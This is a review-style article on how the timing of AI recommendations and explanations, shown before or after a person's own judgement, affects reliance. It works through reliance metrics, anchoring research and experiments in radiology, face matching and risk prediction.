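# AI explanations before and after a person's own judgement, and how their timing affects reliance

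## What is shown to the person, and in what order

AI decision support is software that proposes an answer to a case and leaves the final decision to a person. Researchers have tested it on many kinds of case, including medical images, loan applications and university students who may drop out. The person can see the software's answer before or after working out their own, and a growing number of experiments test whether that order changes the decision.

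A doctor in an emergency department is deciding whether a patient's wrist is broken. Next to the X-ray, an AI tool displays the words "fracture present" and a coloured patch over the part of the image that counted most towards that answer. The words are the recommendation, which is the answer the AI proposes for this case. The patch is the explanation, a term that covers whatever the AI shows in support of its recommendation, including a list of features or a written rationale on other systems. The doctor can agree or disagree with the recommendation, and the explanation should give a reason for doing one or the other.

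Reliance means following the AI's recommendation, regardless of how much the doctor would say they trust the tool. A doctor overrelies on the AI by giving its answer as the final one when it is wrong, and underrelies by rejecting its answer when it is right.

### The events of a single decision

The X-ray appears on the doctor's screen, the doctor forms a view, the AI's recommendation appears, its explanation appears, and the doctor gives a final answer. The X-ray has to come first and the final answer last, but designers can rearrange the three steps in between. They can also add a step in which the doctor records a first answer before seeing any AI output.

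| Design | What happens, in order |
|---|---|
| One-step workflow | X-ray, recommendation and explanation appear together; the doctor answers once |
| Two-step workflow | X-ray; the doctor records a first answer; recommendation and explanation appear; the doctor keeps or revises the answer |
| On-demand display | X-ray; recommendation and explanation appear only if the doctor asks; the doctor answers |
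| Forced delay | X-ray; a fixed wait; recommendation and explanation appear; the doctor answers |
| Explanation without a recommendation | X-ray; the AI shows evidence but proposes no answer; the doctor answers |

The terms one-step and two-step are adapted from *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026). *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested the two-step workflow, on-demand display and a forced delay in one experiment. Participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates on a plate of food with a similar-tasting one. Some had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion. Others chose first and could update their choice after seeing the suggestion. Another group saw a message for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image before the suggestion appeared. The researchers included the button because unsolicited advice that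 contradicts a person's first idea can provoke resistance, so it may be better to wait until the person asks.

No screen layout determines when the doctor forms their own view. A careful doctor in a one-step workflow can study the wrist for a minute before looking at the AI's panel, while a tired doctor in a forced delay can spend the 30 seconds thinking about something else. Only the two-step workflow records what the doctor thought unaided, and even that record may be a guess entered to get to the AI's answer.

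The one-step workflow can also present information in sequence. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) showed the recommendation first, then a written explanation that appeared word by word, and the answer buttons only once the text was complete. A single experiment can also mix workflows. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked people who said they immediately knew an answer to give it before seeing the AI's, and showed everyone else the AI's answer straight away.

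Removing the recommendation altogether is a larger change than moving it. An explanation then has nothing to support, so what the doctor sees is better described as evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) counts "evaluative AI", a proposal of this kind that Miller made in 2023, among the approaches that get people to consider the evidence for themselves. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) reports an experiment with pilots in which, in one scenario, heavy traffic made Hanover a bad choice of airport and the AI system had no information about traffic. Pilots who received recommendations were six times as likely as pilots with the baseline system to choose Hanover without considering the traffic. The size of this effect is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 39.18), and its statistical significance depends on a one-sided test. Still, the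 researchers sensibly concluded that pilots who reason forward from the situation are better placed to notice what the system leaves out.

### Why timing became a question

Designers originally expected the content of an explanation to help people decide whether to accept the AI's answer. If the coloured patch lies over the edge of a bandage rather than bone, the doctor has a reason to reject "fracture present". On this view, it hardly matters when the patch appears, as long as the doctor sees it before answering.

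*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms next to suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The experimenters had made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong. On those cases, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The experimenters varied whether the suggestions were correct, not when they appeared. Switching such tools off is an unattractive remedy because junior doctors are also the group that a correct alert helps most, as *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* points out.

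To test whether explanations help, an experimenter has to keep the recommendation the same and add the explanation. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) is an early example of this design. People decided more accurately with an AI prediction than without one, but adding an explanation made no significant difference. The researchers noted that without a group that saw only the prediction, they might well have credited the explanation with the whole gain.

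The best recent summary is Haag's (2026) meta-analysis of 27 articles, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. It reports each effect as a standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. People who had both a recommendation and an explanation outperformed people with no AI support by 0.52, and people with only the recommendation by 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). The 0.09 may be too high, because the explanation added 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias but only 0.05, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, in studies with a low risk.

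Haag's outcome is task performance, and an average effect near zero on that measure is compatible with a lot of overreliance. Suppose adding the coloured patch leads the doctor to accept four more correct recommendations and four more wrong ones in every hundred X-rays. The doctor now follows the tool in eight more cases, but accuracy is unchanged.

Something like this seems to have happened in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues. All 320 participants saw an AI recommendation while they predicted people's incomes or whether students would pass a course, and some groups also saw a written explanation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People who saw a neutrally worded explanation followed the AI more often than people who saw only the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, much of this increase came from cases in which the AI was wrong.

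Palod and colleagues report a similar result from 125 people who judged AI answers, half of them wrong, to hard science and mathematics problems. They describe the usual one-sided explanations as persuasive but not informative, though in their data these explanations raised acceptance of correct answers more than acceptance of wrong ones. People accepted 75.0% of correct answers when they saw an explanation arguing for the AI's answer, against 60.9% when they saw the answer alone. Acceptance of wrong answers, calculated from the reported accuracy, rose from about 53% to about 58%. Explanations that argued both for and against the answer lowered acceptance of wrong answers to about 47%. With 25 people in each group, none of these differences is very certain.

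Some explanations have also clearly helped. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), people answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with AI recommendations that were right 60% of the time. People who saw only the recommendation answered 48.5% correctly. People who also saw an explanation written by a language model answered 72.5% correctly, well above the AI's own accuracy. They followed more of its correct answers and corrected more of its wrong ones.

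One plausible reason for the difference is how much work it takes to check the AI's answer. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) describes experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which an AI proposed an exit from a maze. Turn-by-turn directions did not reduce overreliance, since checking them was as much work as solving the maze. A highlighted path that visibly ran into a wall did reduce it, most of all in the hardest mazes. The patch on the X-ray is a doubtful case by this standard, because it shows the doctor where to look, but the doctor still has to decide whether the faint line under it is a break, which was the original task.

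If people often fail to check explanations that they could check, the obvious next step is to change the conditions under which they see them. Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* and concluded that explanations are often not enough to improve accuracy or curb automation bias (the tendency to favour automated advice over one's own judgement), and that the most promising interventions target the user's engagement. Changing when the explanation appears is one of the easiest ways to try this.

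### Fast and deliberate thinking

The usual argument for expecting order to matter draws on dual-process theories from psychology, which distinguish fast, effortless thinking from slow, effortful thinking, often called System 1 and System 2. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) dates the modern versions of these theories from the 1970s onward and lists Wason and Evans among the first to propose one.

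Buçinca and colleagues applied the distinction to AI advice. Checking an explanation takes effort, which people dislike, so the doctor probably does not weigh each coloured patch on its merits. After enough X-rays the doctor settles on a rule of thumb, such as "this tool is usually right", and may take the mere presence of a patch as another sign that the tool is competent.

The order should therefore affect how much people rely on the AI. A doctor who sees "fracture present" straight away can apply the rule of thumb and move on to the next patient. If the doctor must answer first, there is no output to apply the rule to, so they have to look at the bone. They can then compare the AI's output with their own view. Buçinca and colleagues call designs with this aim "cognitive forcing", a term from medicine for interventions that make people think about a case before deciding.

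They offer this as a hypothesis about the mechanism, and there are reasons to be careful with it. Keren and Schul, whose objection *The Hitchhiker's Guide* also reports, argued that thinking does not divide neatly into two types by speed, effort and awareness, because a process can be fast yet deliberate, or slow yet automatic. For example, it is hard to say which type of thinking an experienced radiologist uses to spot a fracture in one second. Answering first also does not guarantee slow thinking, since a first answer can be hasty.

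A changed answer does not show whether the person saw something new or deferred to the AI. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reassessed mammograms after seeing AI output and gave their reasons when they changed something. When they changed the rating, some had noticed a finding they had overlooked, and about as many had trusted the AI more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI.

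The two-step workflow does seem to change where people spend their attention. Participants in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) chose first and then saw the recommendation and explanation together, and they spent much less time on the AI's output when it confirmed their choice. This pattern helps the doctor when the tool disagrees, but if both miss the fracture, the doctor will give the least scrutiny to the explanation that might have exposed the error.

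### Three effects, and a bundle

Order could affect the doctor's judgement in several ways, including anchoring, commitment and default bias. Anchoring is the tendency for a value or answer seen early to pull later judgements towards it, as when reading "fracture present" makes a faint line look like a break. Commitment is the tendency to hold on to an answer already given, so a doctor who has recorded "no fracture" may defend it against a correct recommendation. Default bias is the tendency to keep whatever results from doing nothing, which means deciding without the AI's output when the display is on-demand and with it when the display is automatic.

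Anchoring and commitment complicate the choice between showing the AI's output before or after the doctor's first answer. Showing it afterwards should reduce the AI's influence on the doctor's initial view, but it also gives the doctor a position to defend.

Another difficulty is that most experiments on order change the timing of the recommendation and the explanation together. In the food experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, participants had to click a button, wait or give a first answer, depending on the condition, before they saw either. If participants then accept fewer wrong recommendations, that may be entirely because the recommendation came later, and not because of the explanation.

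In a separate study, Cohen and colleagues showed 27 people solving visual puzzles a recommendation and its explanation one at a time. Participants answered alone, then saw the recommendation and could revise, then saw the explanation and could revise again. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the recommendation and was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence, on a five-point scale, changed little after the recommendation (3.66 to 3.61) and rose to 3.81 after the explanation. In these puzzles, then, the explanation made people more confident in their answers but did not make the answers more accurate. But the explanation always came last, after participants had already answered twice, so the study doesn't show what effect the explanation would have had if they had seen it first.

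## Measuring reliance under different orders

To compare how much people rely on the AI under different orders, a researcher first has to choose how to measure reliance. Two reasonable measures can give opposite rankings of the same two workflows.

In the wrist X-ray example, a complete record of one case contains four answers: the doctor's first answer (h), the AI's recommendation (a), the doctor's final answer (f) and the correct answer (y). Researchers calculate five rates from these answers.

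| Rate | Cases counted | Divided by | Needs a first answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match rate | h = a | all cases | yes |
| Agreement rate | f = a | all cases | no |
| Switch rate | h ≠ a and f = a | cases with h ≠ a | yes |
| Overreliance rate | f = a and a ≠ y | cases with a ≠ y | no |
| Underreliance rate | f ≠ a and a = y | cases with a = y | no |

People rarely abandon an answer that the AI has just confirmed. If they never do, a simple equation links the first three rates:

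agreement rate = match rate + (1 − match rate) × switch rate

A doctor can reach a high agreement rate by switching often or by thinking like the AI in the first place. Spillner and colleagues likewise note that for people with a high match rate, a high agreement rate may only mean that their intuitions resemble the AI's. Among their participants, the agreement rate and the switch rate correlated at .70, but part of that correlation follows from the equation, since switches are one of the two components of agreement.

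A one-step workflow does not record h, the person's judgement before seeing the AI's answer. If a doctor enters "fracture present" beside a panel showing the same words, they may have adopted the AI's answer or seen the break themselves, and the record is the same either way.

### One hundred cases

Suppose a doctor in a two-step workflow answers yes or no to "is there a fracture?" on 100 X-rays, and the AI is right on 80 of them.

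| | AI right (80 cases) | AI wrong (20 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| First answer matches the AI's | 56 | 6 |
| First answer differs, doctor switches | 12 | 4 |
| First answer differs, doctor keeps it | 12 | 10 |

The match rate is 62%. In the other 38 cases the doctor switches 16 times, so the switch rate is 42% and the agreement rate is 78%.

On the 20 X-rays that the AI gets wrong, the doctor ends up with the AI's wrong answer 10 times, so overreliance is 50%. But the doctor had already made 6 of those mistakes before seeing any AI output, so the AI caused at most 4. The true number may be slightly lower, because some people change their minds on a second look even without an AI.

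On the 80 X-rays that the AI gets right, the doctor rejects its answer 12 times, so underreliance is 15%. The doctor's first answers were correct on 70 X-rays: the 56 on which doctor and AI were both right, and the 14 on which the doctor disagreed with a wrong AI. Switching gains 12 correct answers and loses 4, so accuracy rises to 78%. (It is a coincidence that accuracy and the agreement rate are equal here.)

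A researcher who had used the one-step workflow and got the same final answers would know that the doctor made 10 mistakes out of 20, but not that 6 of them had nothing to do with the AI. Another doctor could have made all 10 mistakes unaided and would have the same overreliance rate.

Adding a group that works without the AI solves part of the problem. If unaided doctors make 6 of these mistakes on average and doctors with the AI make 10, the AI presumably accounts for the difference. But this is a net figure for the group, so it doesn't show on which X-rays doctors followed the AI. And if some doctors move toward the AI's answer while others move away from it, the two effects partly cancel.

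The split between 6 and 4 has a counterpart in real data. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled 10 datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfake videos, with AI recommendations but no explanations. The AI was right in 77% of cases, and people's own judgement differed from the AI's in about a third of cases. When they disagreed, people adopted the AI's answer 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own 80% of the time if it was wrong. Out of every 100 cases, the AI was wrong in about 23. People disagreed with it in about 13 of those, so they had made the same mistake unaided in about 10. Switching to the AI's answer added 2 or 3 more cases of agreement with a wrong AI. On this rough arithmetic from pooled averages, about four-fifths of the final answers that agreed with a wrong AI were mistakes people had made without its help.

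Berger and colleagues also looked at what a second person would have answered, without seeing the AI's answer, in cases where the first person and the AI disagreed. When the first person was right and the AI was wrong, the second person gave the AI's wrong answer 53% of the time. People who saw the wrong recommendation switched to it only 20% of the time. Cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too, so a lot of agreement with wrong recommendations is not evidence that the AI influenced people.

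### A result that depends on the denominator

This problem decides the outcome of Experiment 2 in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026). In it, 86 people judged whether two photographs showed the same man. Each person judged 40 pairs alone, 40 in a one-step workflow, and 40 in a variant of the two-step workflow in which the AI's recommendation appeared only if it contradicted the person's first answer. The AI was right on 37 of every 40 pairs (92.5%). No condition included an explanation, so the experiment changed the timing of only the recommendation, and it also changed whether people saw the recommendation when they agreed with the AI.

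The researchers report overreliance as a share of all decisions, including those on which the AI was right. People accepted a wrong recommendation after seeing it in 2.12% of decisions in the one-step workflow, and in 0.9% when it appeared only if their first answer disagreed with it. In another 1.92% of decisions in the disagreement condition, the first answer already matched a wrong recommendation, so nothing appeared on the screen and the mistake stood. Adding these matches brings the total for the disagreement condition to 2.82%, which is higher than in the one-step workflow.

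The percentages are easier to follow as counts. Each condition contained 3,440 decisions, and the AI was wrong in 258 of them.

| When the AI was wrong (258 decisions) | One-step | Shown only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Person makes the same mistake, sees no recommendation | none | 66 |
| Person sees the recommendation and accepts it | 73 | 31 |
| Person sees the recommendation and rejects it | 185 | 161 |

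Overreliance in the disagreement condition is 31 out of 192 (16%) as a share of the wrong recommendations that people saw, but 97 out of 258 (38%) as a share of all cases in which the AI was wrong. In the one-step workflow, it is 73 out of 258 (28%) by either measure.

Counting only the recommendations that people saw makes the comparison unfair, because it removes the decisions in which people were fooled by the same faces as the AI from one condition but not the other. Counting every case is fairer, since the researchers rotated the pairs so that each one appeared in every condition. It also fits their analysis of accuracy, in which people did significantly worse in the disagreement condition when the AI was wrong.

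Neither figure measures the influence of the recommendation by itself. A rough estimate can use the first answers in the disagreement condition as a proxy for what people in the one-step workflow would have answered unaided. People made 66 mistakes unaided and 73 with the wrong recommendation in view from the start, a net increase of 7. Showing it after a disagreement led to 31 switches from a correct answer to a wrong one. On this estimate, the delayed recommendation caused more errors, the opposite of what one would infer from the 0.9% figure. This result is tentative, because the AI was wrong on only 9 of the 120 pairs, and the researchers warn that they had little statistical power for these cases.

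The paper's abstract concludes that delayed or selective presentation could reduce overreliance "at the cost of underreliance on correct advice". This seems to conflict with the results of Experiment 2, where underreliance was also lower in the disagreement condition, at 4.01% of decisions against 5.58%. The denominator explains this too. When the AI was right, people's first answers contradicted it in only 10.62% of cases, but they kept their wrong answer in 40.83% of those cases after seeing the correct recommendation. In the one-step workflow, they rejected about 6% of correct recommendations.

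People who had already given a wrong answer often kept it despite a correct recommendation, and in that sense the abstract is right. But the 41% covers only people who had just made a mistake, while the 6% covers everyone, including the large majority who would have been right anyway. Of all the cases in which the AI was right, people finished with the wrong answer in 4.3% when the recommendation followed a disagreement and 6.0% in the one-step workflow. The abstract also covers two experiments with on-demand displays, in which people could miss a correct recommendation or a supporting score by not asking for it. In Experiment 2 alone, both halves of the abstract's conclusion reverse when all cases are counted.

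The two reversals nearly cancel out in overall accuracy, which was 93.17% in the disagreement condition and 92.3% (calculated by subtraction) in the one-step workflow. The difference was not statistically significant.

### Following too seldom, or in the wrong cases

A doctor who gives too many wrong answers may be following the AI too often, too rarely, or about as often as they should but on the wrong X-rays. Rates of overreliance and underreliance mix these problems. The doctor in the worked example got 78 cases right, and the AI alone would have got 80, so the doctor would have done better by following the AI every time. Yet their overreliance rate is 50% and their underreliance rate only 15%, which seems to suggest they should follow it less.

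Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point out that published studies run into this contradiction. They define reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own, which is the switch rate under another name. They then compare the person's score with three others. In the worked example, with one point for each correct answer, these are:

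- **Baseline (80 points).** This is the better of two fixed policies, always keeping one's first answer (70) or always taking the AI's (80).
- **Benchmark (94 points).** An ideal decision-maker looks at the case and both answers, and picks whichever is more likely to be right. If the X-rays contain enough information to settle every disagreement, this person misses only the 6 cases in which doctor and AI are both wrong.
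- **Benchmark at the doctor's own switch rate (86 points).** This ideal decision-maker may switch only 16 times, as the doctor did, but chooses the 16 best cases.

The gap between 94 and 86 is the reliance loss, which comes from switching too often or too seldom overall. The gap between 86 and the doctor's 78 is the discrimination loss, which comes from failing to tell good recommendations from bad ones. Guo and colleagues divide both by the distance between the benchmark and the baseline. With R for the benchmark, R₀ for the baseline, Rₘ for the benchmark at the person's own switch rate and B for the person's actual score, the formulas are:

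reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀)

In the example, both are 8/14, or 0.57. The doctor switches in 42% of disagreements, but the ideal is 63%. The doctor loses as many correct answers by switching too rarely as by switching for the wrong X-rays.

The benchmark of 94 is generous. If nothing on the X-rays helped to settle a disagreement, the ideal policy would be to take the AI's answer every time, which would score 80. The true benchmark usually lies between these extremes, and Guo and colleagues estimate an upper and a lower bound. They also argue that an explanation can help real people get closer to the benchmark but can't raise it, because the explanation is derived from the case and the recommendation, which the ideal decision-maker already has.

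Berger and colleagues make a similar split using signal detection theory, where d′ measures how well people tell correct recommendations from wrong ones and c measures their tendency to reject recommendations, whether correct or wrong. The pooled rates above, 34% adoption of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, give a d′ of about 0.43, where zero would mean no ability to tell them apart, and a c of about 0.63, which is a clear leaning towards rejection. If a workflow raises c without changing d′, people have become warier of the AI but no better at judging when it is right.

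The remedy depends on whether the problem is how often people follow the AI or how well they spot its mistakes. In one dataset, people had to identify fake hotel reviews. They were right 51% of the time unaided and the AI was right 87% of the time, so following it more often would have helped. When judging whether book reviews were positive or negative, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, so only getting better at spotting its mistakes (a higher d′) could have helped much. Berger and colleagues found no clear pattern in how explanations affected d′ in the four datasets that included them.

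Guo and colleagues found a similar result when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021), which varied the type of explanation but not its timing. People followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions, and explanations did not significantly reduce either kind of loss.

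### The reanalysed experiment on order

One of the experiments that Guo and colleagues reanalysed did vary the order. In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) asked 531 laypeople in the United States to read short profiles of offenders and predict whether each would be arrested again within three years. After 14 practice cases with feedback, participants judged 25 offenders with help from a statistical tool that was right about two-thirds of the time. In the one-step arm, 260 people saw the tool's risk estimate together with the profile. In the two-step arm, 271 people answered first, then saw the estimate and could revise their answer. The tool gave a percentage and no explanation, so the experiment varied only the timing of the recommendation. In the two-step arm, only revised answers counted towards the bonus. The researchers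 did not tell participants this because they wanted them to take their first answers seriously.

People gave a percentage as well as a yes or no. For percentages a switch rate makes little sense, because people can move part of the way. Fogliato and colleagues used a measure called influence, or weight of advice:

influence = (f − h) / (a − h)

Someone who first estimates a 40% risk, sees the tool's estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has an influence of 0.5. The measure needs a first answer, so the researchers could calculate it only for the two-step arm. They had to compare the arms with other measures, such as the distance between people's final estimates and the tool's. They looked for anchoring in the one-step arm and found none. Final estimates were significantly closer to the tool's in the two-step arm, and accuracy was nearly identical in both arms.

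How much people seemed to rely on the tool also differed between their two answers. They moved their risk percentages substantially towards the tool's estimate but rarely changed their yes-or-no predictions of a new arrest. Many predicted a new arrest even when they put the risk well below 50%, so a large change in the percentage could leave the prediction unchanged. A researcher who had collected only the yes-or-no answers might have concluded that people largely ignored the tool.

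In their reanalysis, Guo and colleagues found that the two arms differed despite their similar accuracy. The baseline was slightly higher in the one-step arm, so the same score there was a worse result relative to what was possible. Reliance loss was lower in the two-step arm, for both percentages and yes-or-no answers, while discrimination loss was slightly higher. People who answered first came closer to following the tool as often as they should, but they were no better at choosing which cases to follow it in.

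This reading is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the formulas make it appear. Calculating either loss requires the person's unaided answer, and none was recorded in the one-step arm for these 25 cases. Any figure for that arm must therefore use a substitute for the missing answers, and the reliability of the comparison between the arms depends on that substitute.

### Why reported trust is a poor substitute

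How much people say they trusted an AI is only loosely related to how much they relied on it. This limits the value of asking them afterwards when a one-step workflow has left no record of their first answers. Among the participants of Spillner and colleagues, reported trust correlated with the agreement rate at only .25. Some earlier studies they cite also found a weak correlation, while others found that reported trust did not predict behaviour at all.

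Reported trust is only loosely related to reliance, for several reasons. A doctor may report high trust because the AI keeps confirming what they already think, in which case they have hardly relied on it. Another doctor may distrust the AI and still agree with it on most X-rays, because both can recognise an obvious fracture. Whether someone follows a recommendation also depends on how confident they are in their own answer and how much is at stake. A questionnaire at the end of a session yields one overall score, which doesn't show whether the doctor followed the AI on the right cases.

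Kokje and colleagues describe a face-matching experiment by Howard and colleagues (2020) in which people said they trusted an AI's judgement more than another person's, but performed about equally well with either. In a later face-matching experiment by Carragher and colleagues (2024), however, people who were more trusting of automation gained more from the AI's help.

Reported confidence has similar limits. In the disagreement condition of Experiment 2, Kokje and colleagues asked people how sure they were of their second answer. People who had switched from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one were no more confident than people who had ended up with a wrong answer, so their ratings did not reflect that they had been right to follow the AI.

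## Anchoring on an explanation seen first

The idea of anchoring comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), an article on the mental shortcuts people use to estimate things they don't know. People often start from an initial value and adjust it, but they typically adjust too little, so different starting points lead to different answers.

In their best-known demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among participants given 10, and 45 among those given 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

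People can also supply the starting value themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median answer was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and 512 among students who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups presumably multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated. In a two-step workflow, the doctor's own first answer could serve as the starting value.

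These experiments varied the starting value, but not whether people saw it before or after the relevant information. *Bias by Necessity* (2026), a preprint, reports an experiment that varied this order. Some participants saw a number (the anchor) before reading background information, and others saw it afterwards. Both groups then gave an estimate. The researchers divided the distance between the estimate and the anchor by the distance between the true value and the anchor, so a lower score means a stronger pull towards the anchor. The average score was 0.51 when the anchor came first and 0.68 when the background came first. The size of the effect is unclear because the paper reports 0.52 standard deviations, but its averages and spreads imply about 0.8.

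### Anchoring, good advice and automation bias

The number on the wheel contained no information, so any influence it had was a mistake. An AI's recommendation is different, since a tool that is usually right gives the doctor a good reason to change their mind. Wilson, a psychologist who studied the influence of arbitrary values, treats that influence as only one type of anchoring effect.

For numerical estimates, one can work out how far a person should move. Suppose a pathologist and an AI both estimate the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample. Their errors are unrelated, and neither tends to guess too high or too low. If the pathologist's errors have a standard deviation of s and the AI's have a standard deviation of t, the most accurate mixture of the two estimates gives the AI this weight:

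best weight on the AI = s² / (s² + t²)

If the pathologist and the AI are equally accurate, the weight is 0.5 and the pathologist should move halfway to the AI's figure. If the AI's errors are half as large as the pathologist's, the weight is 0.8 and the pathologist should move 80% of the way. Moving only 30% of the way would then underuse the AI's advice.

Automation bias concerns where advice comes from, while anchoring concerns when it arrives. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, treat anchoring as a facet of automation bias, and either can lead a doctor to accept a wrong answer. But researchers test for them differently. They can detect automation bias by keeping the advice the same and changing its label from "AI" to "colleague". To detect anchoring, they have to keep both the advice and the label the same and change whether the advice comes before or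 after the person's own judgement.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a paper on how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, reproduces results from an experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022). The experiment gave laypeople identical advice labelled as coming from either a human or an AI, and they revised their answers in much the same way under both labels. At least on those tasks, the advice's influence had little to do with whether it came from a machine.

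### Starting point or spotlight

One way early AI output could affect a doctor is by setting a starting point for their estimate, as in Tversky and Kahneman's account of anchoring. On this account, a doctor who sees that the tool puts the chance of a fracture at 70% starts there, adjusts until the figure seems acceptable, and tends to stop too soon. An explanation would then matter only if it made the starting point more credible.

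Alternatively, early output may direct attention. Strack and Mussweiler, cited in an essay on anchoring at Read the Sequences, argued that considering a value brings to mind evidence that fits it. Someone who wonders whether more than 65% of UN members are African will think of a lot of African countries. If so, the explanation could matter more than the recommendation. A coloured patch draws the doctor's eyes to one possible fracture, and a written rationale lists the reasons for one answer. The doctor may judge that evidence fairly but never look for evidence against the answer, or for a second fracture outside the patch.

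The starting-point account predicts that people with less time will adjust less and end up closer to the anchor. Rebholz, Seida and Papenmeier tested this in four studies with 898 people, reported in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, and could not confirm it. In two of the studies, which departed from the classic design, anchoring disappeared. These results count against the starting-point account, but they don't show that the attention account is right.

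Seeing advice first can also push people away from it. *Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015) reports five studies of advice in general, comparing people who saw advice before forming an opinion with people who made their own estimate first. Those who saw the advice first adjusted away from it, so fewer of their estimates ended up close to it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice* adds that this happened with good, middle-of-the-road advice, while bad advice had more influence on people who saw it first.

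Both results make sense if people adjust from whatever they see first. Adjusting makes their answer worse if the starting value was good, and they don't adjust enough if it was bad. But a researcher who measured anchoring only by closeness to the advice would have concluded that early advice has less influence.

### The flag at 60%

Experts might be less susceptible to anchoring than laypeople, since they have their own way of working through a case. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each radiologist read 40 X-rays of dogs and marked 33 possible findings on each X-ray as present or absent. Eleven used a one-step workflow and eight used a two-step workflow.

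The AI gave each finding a confidence score, and a red triangle marked any finding that scored 60% or more. The AI gave no rationale, so the experiment changed when radiologists saw a recommendation and a confidence score, but included nothing that would have helped them check either.

Final answers matched the AI's on 91% of findings in the one-step workflow and 89% in the two-step workflow. The gap is small partly because most dogs have few of the 33 findings, and everyone, including the AI, usually answers "absent". The gap was wider on findings the AI flagged, where the one-step group marked 71% as present and the two-step group 65%. On findings the AI did not flag, the one-step group marked 7% as present and the two-step group 8%.

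The researchers' best test compares findings just below the 60% threshold with findings just above it. Findings scored 59% and 61% are about equally likely to be real, and the radiologist can read both scores, but only the 61% finding is flagged. The share of radiologists who mark a finding as present should rise smoothly with the score if they respond to the evidence, but jump at 60% if they respond to the flag. The estimated jump was 24 percentage points in the one-step workflow and 11 in the two-step workflow, a statistically significant difference.

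Simple counts on either side of the threshold give a similar picture:

| AI's confidence score | Marked present, one-step | Marked present, two-step |
|---|---|---|
| 55–59%, no flag | 20% | 25% |
| 60–65%, flag | 48% | 40% |

The jump in the two-step group is odd, because these radiologists gave their first answers without seeing any flags and rarely revised them. Perhaps the findings just above the threshold were easier to see than those just below it. Both groups read the same images, so comparing the groups should cancel out any such imbalance. The difference between the groups, 13 points by either method, is therefore a better estimate of the early flag's effect than the 0.24 alone.

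The revisions allow another rough estimate. After seeing the AI's output, the two-step group added 47 flagged findings they had not marked at first, about 4% of all the flagged findings they judged. So without the AI, they would have marked about 61% as present. If the groups were otherwise alike, the flags raised that share by about 4 points when shown after a first answer and by about 10 points when shown from the start.

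The effect nearly vanished for critical findings, which need immediate medical care. Radiologists marked 67% of flagged critical findings as present in the one-step workflow and 65% in the two-step workflow. For non-critical findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. The workflows also differed on findings that radiologists often disagree about (73% and 64%), but hardly at all on the rest. The researchers chose these subgroups after seeing the main results, so the pattern needs confirming.

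They suggest that radiologists put more effort into critical findings. That would fit the attention account, because a flag can't direct someone to a place they have already searched. Participants found the AI most helpful for minor or incidental findings, and complained about time spent searching for flagged findings that they eventually decided weren't there. These comments also fit the attention account, but they were similar in both groups, so they don't explain the difference between the workflows.

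Early flags also made the radiologists agree with one another more, as one would expect if they all anchored on the same output. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement between raters that is 0 at chance level and 1 at complete agreement, was 0.55 in the one-step group and 0.49 in the two-step group. This matters for hospitals that rely on second opinions, because a colleague who has seen the same flag is less of an independent check.

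These results come from 19 people. The researchers estimated in advance that they had about a 60% chance of detecting the effect they expected, and they used a lenient significance level of 0.1. The difference on flagged findings met that level, with a one-sided p-value of 0.07. The threshold result is stronger, but standard errors calculated from so few people tend to be too small. The researchers also picked images that earlier radiologists had disagreed about, showed one view of each dog without its medical history, and set every answer to "absent" at the start. In daily practice, with more information and a real patient, the flags might matter less.

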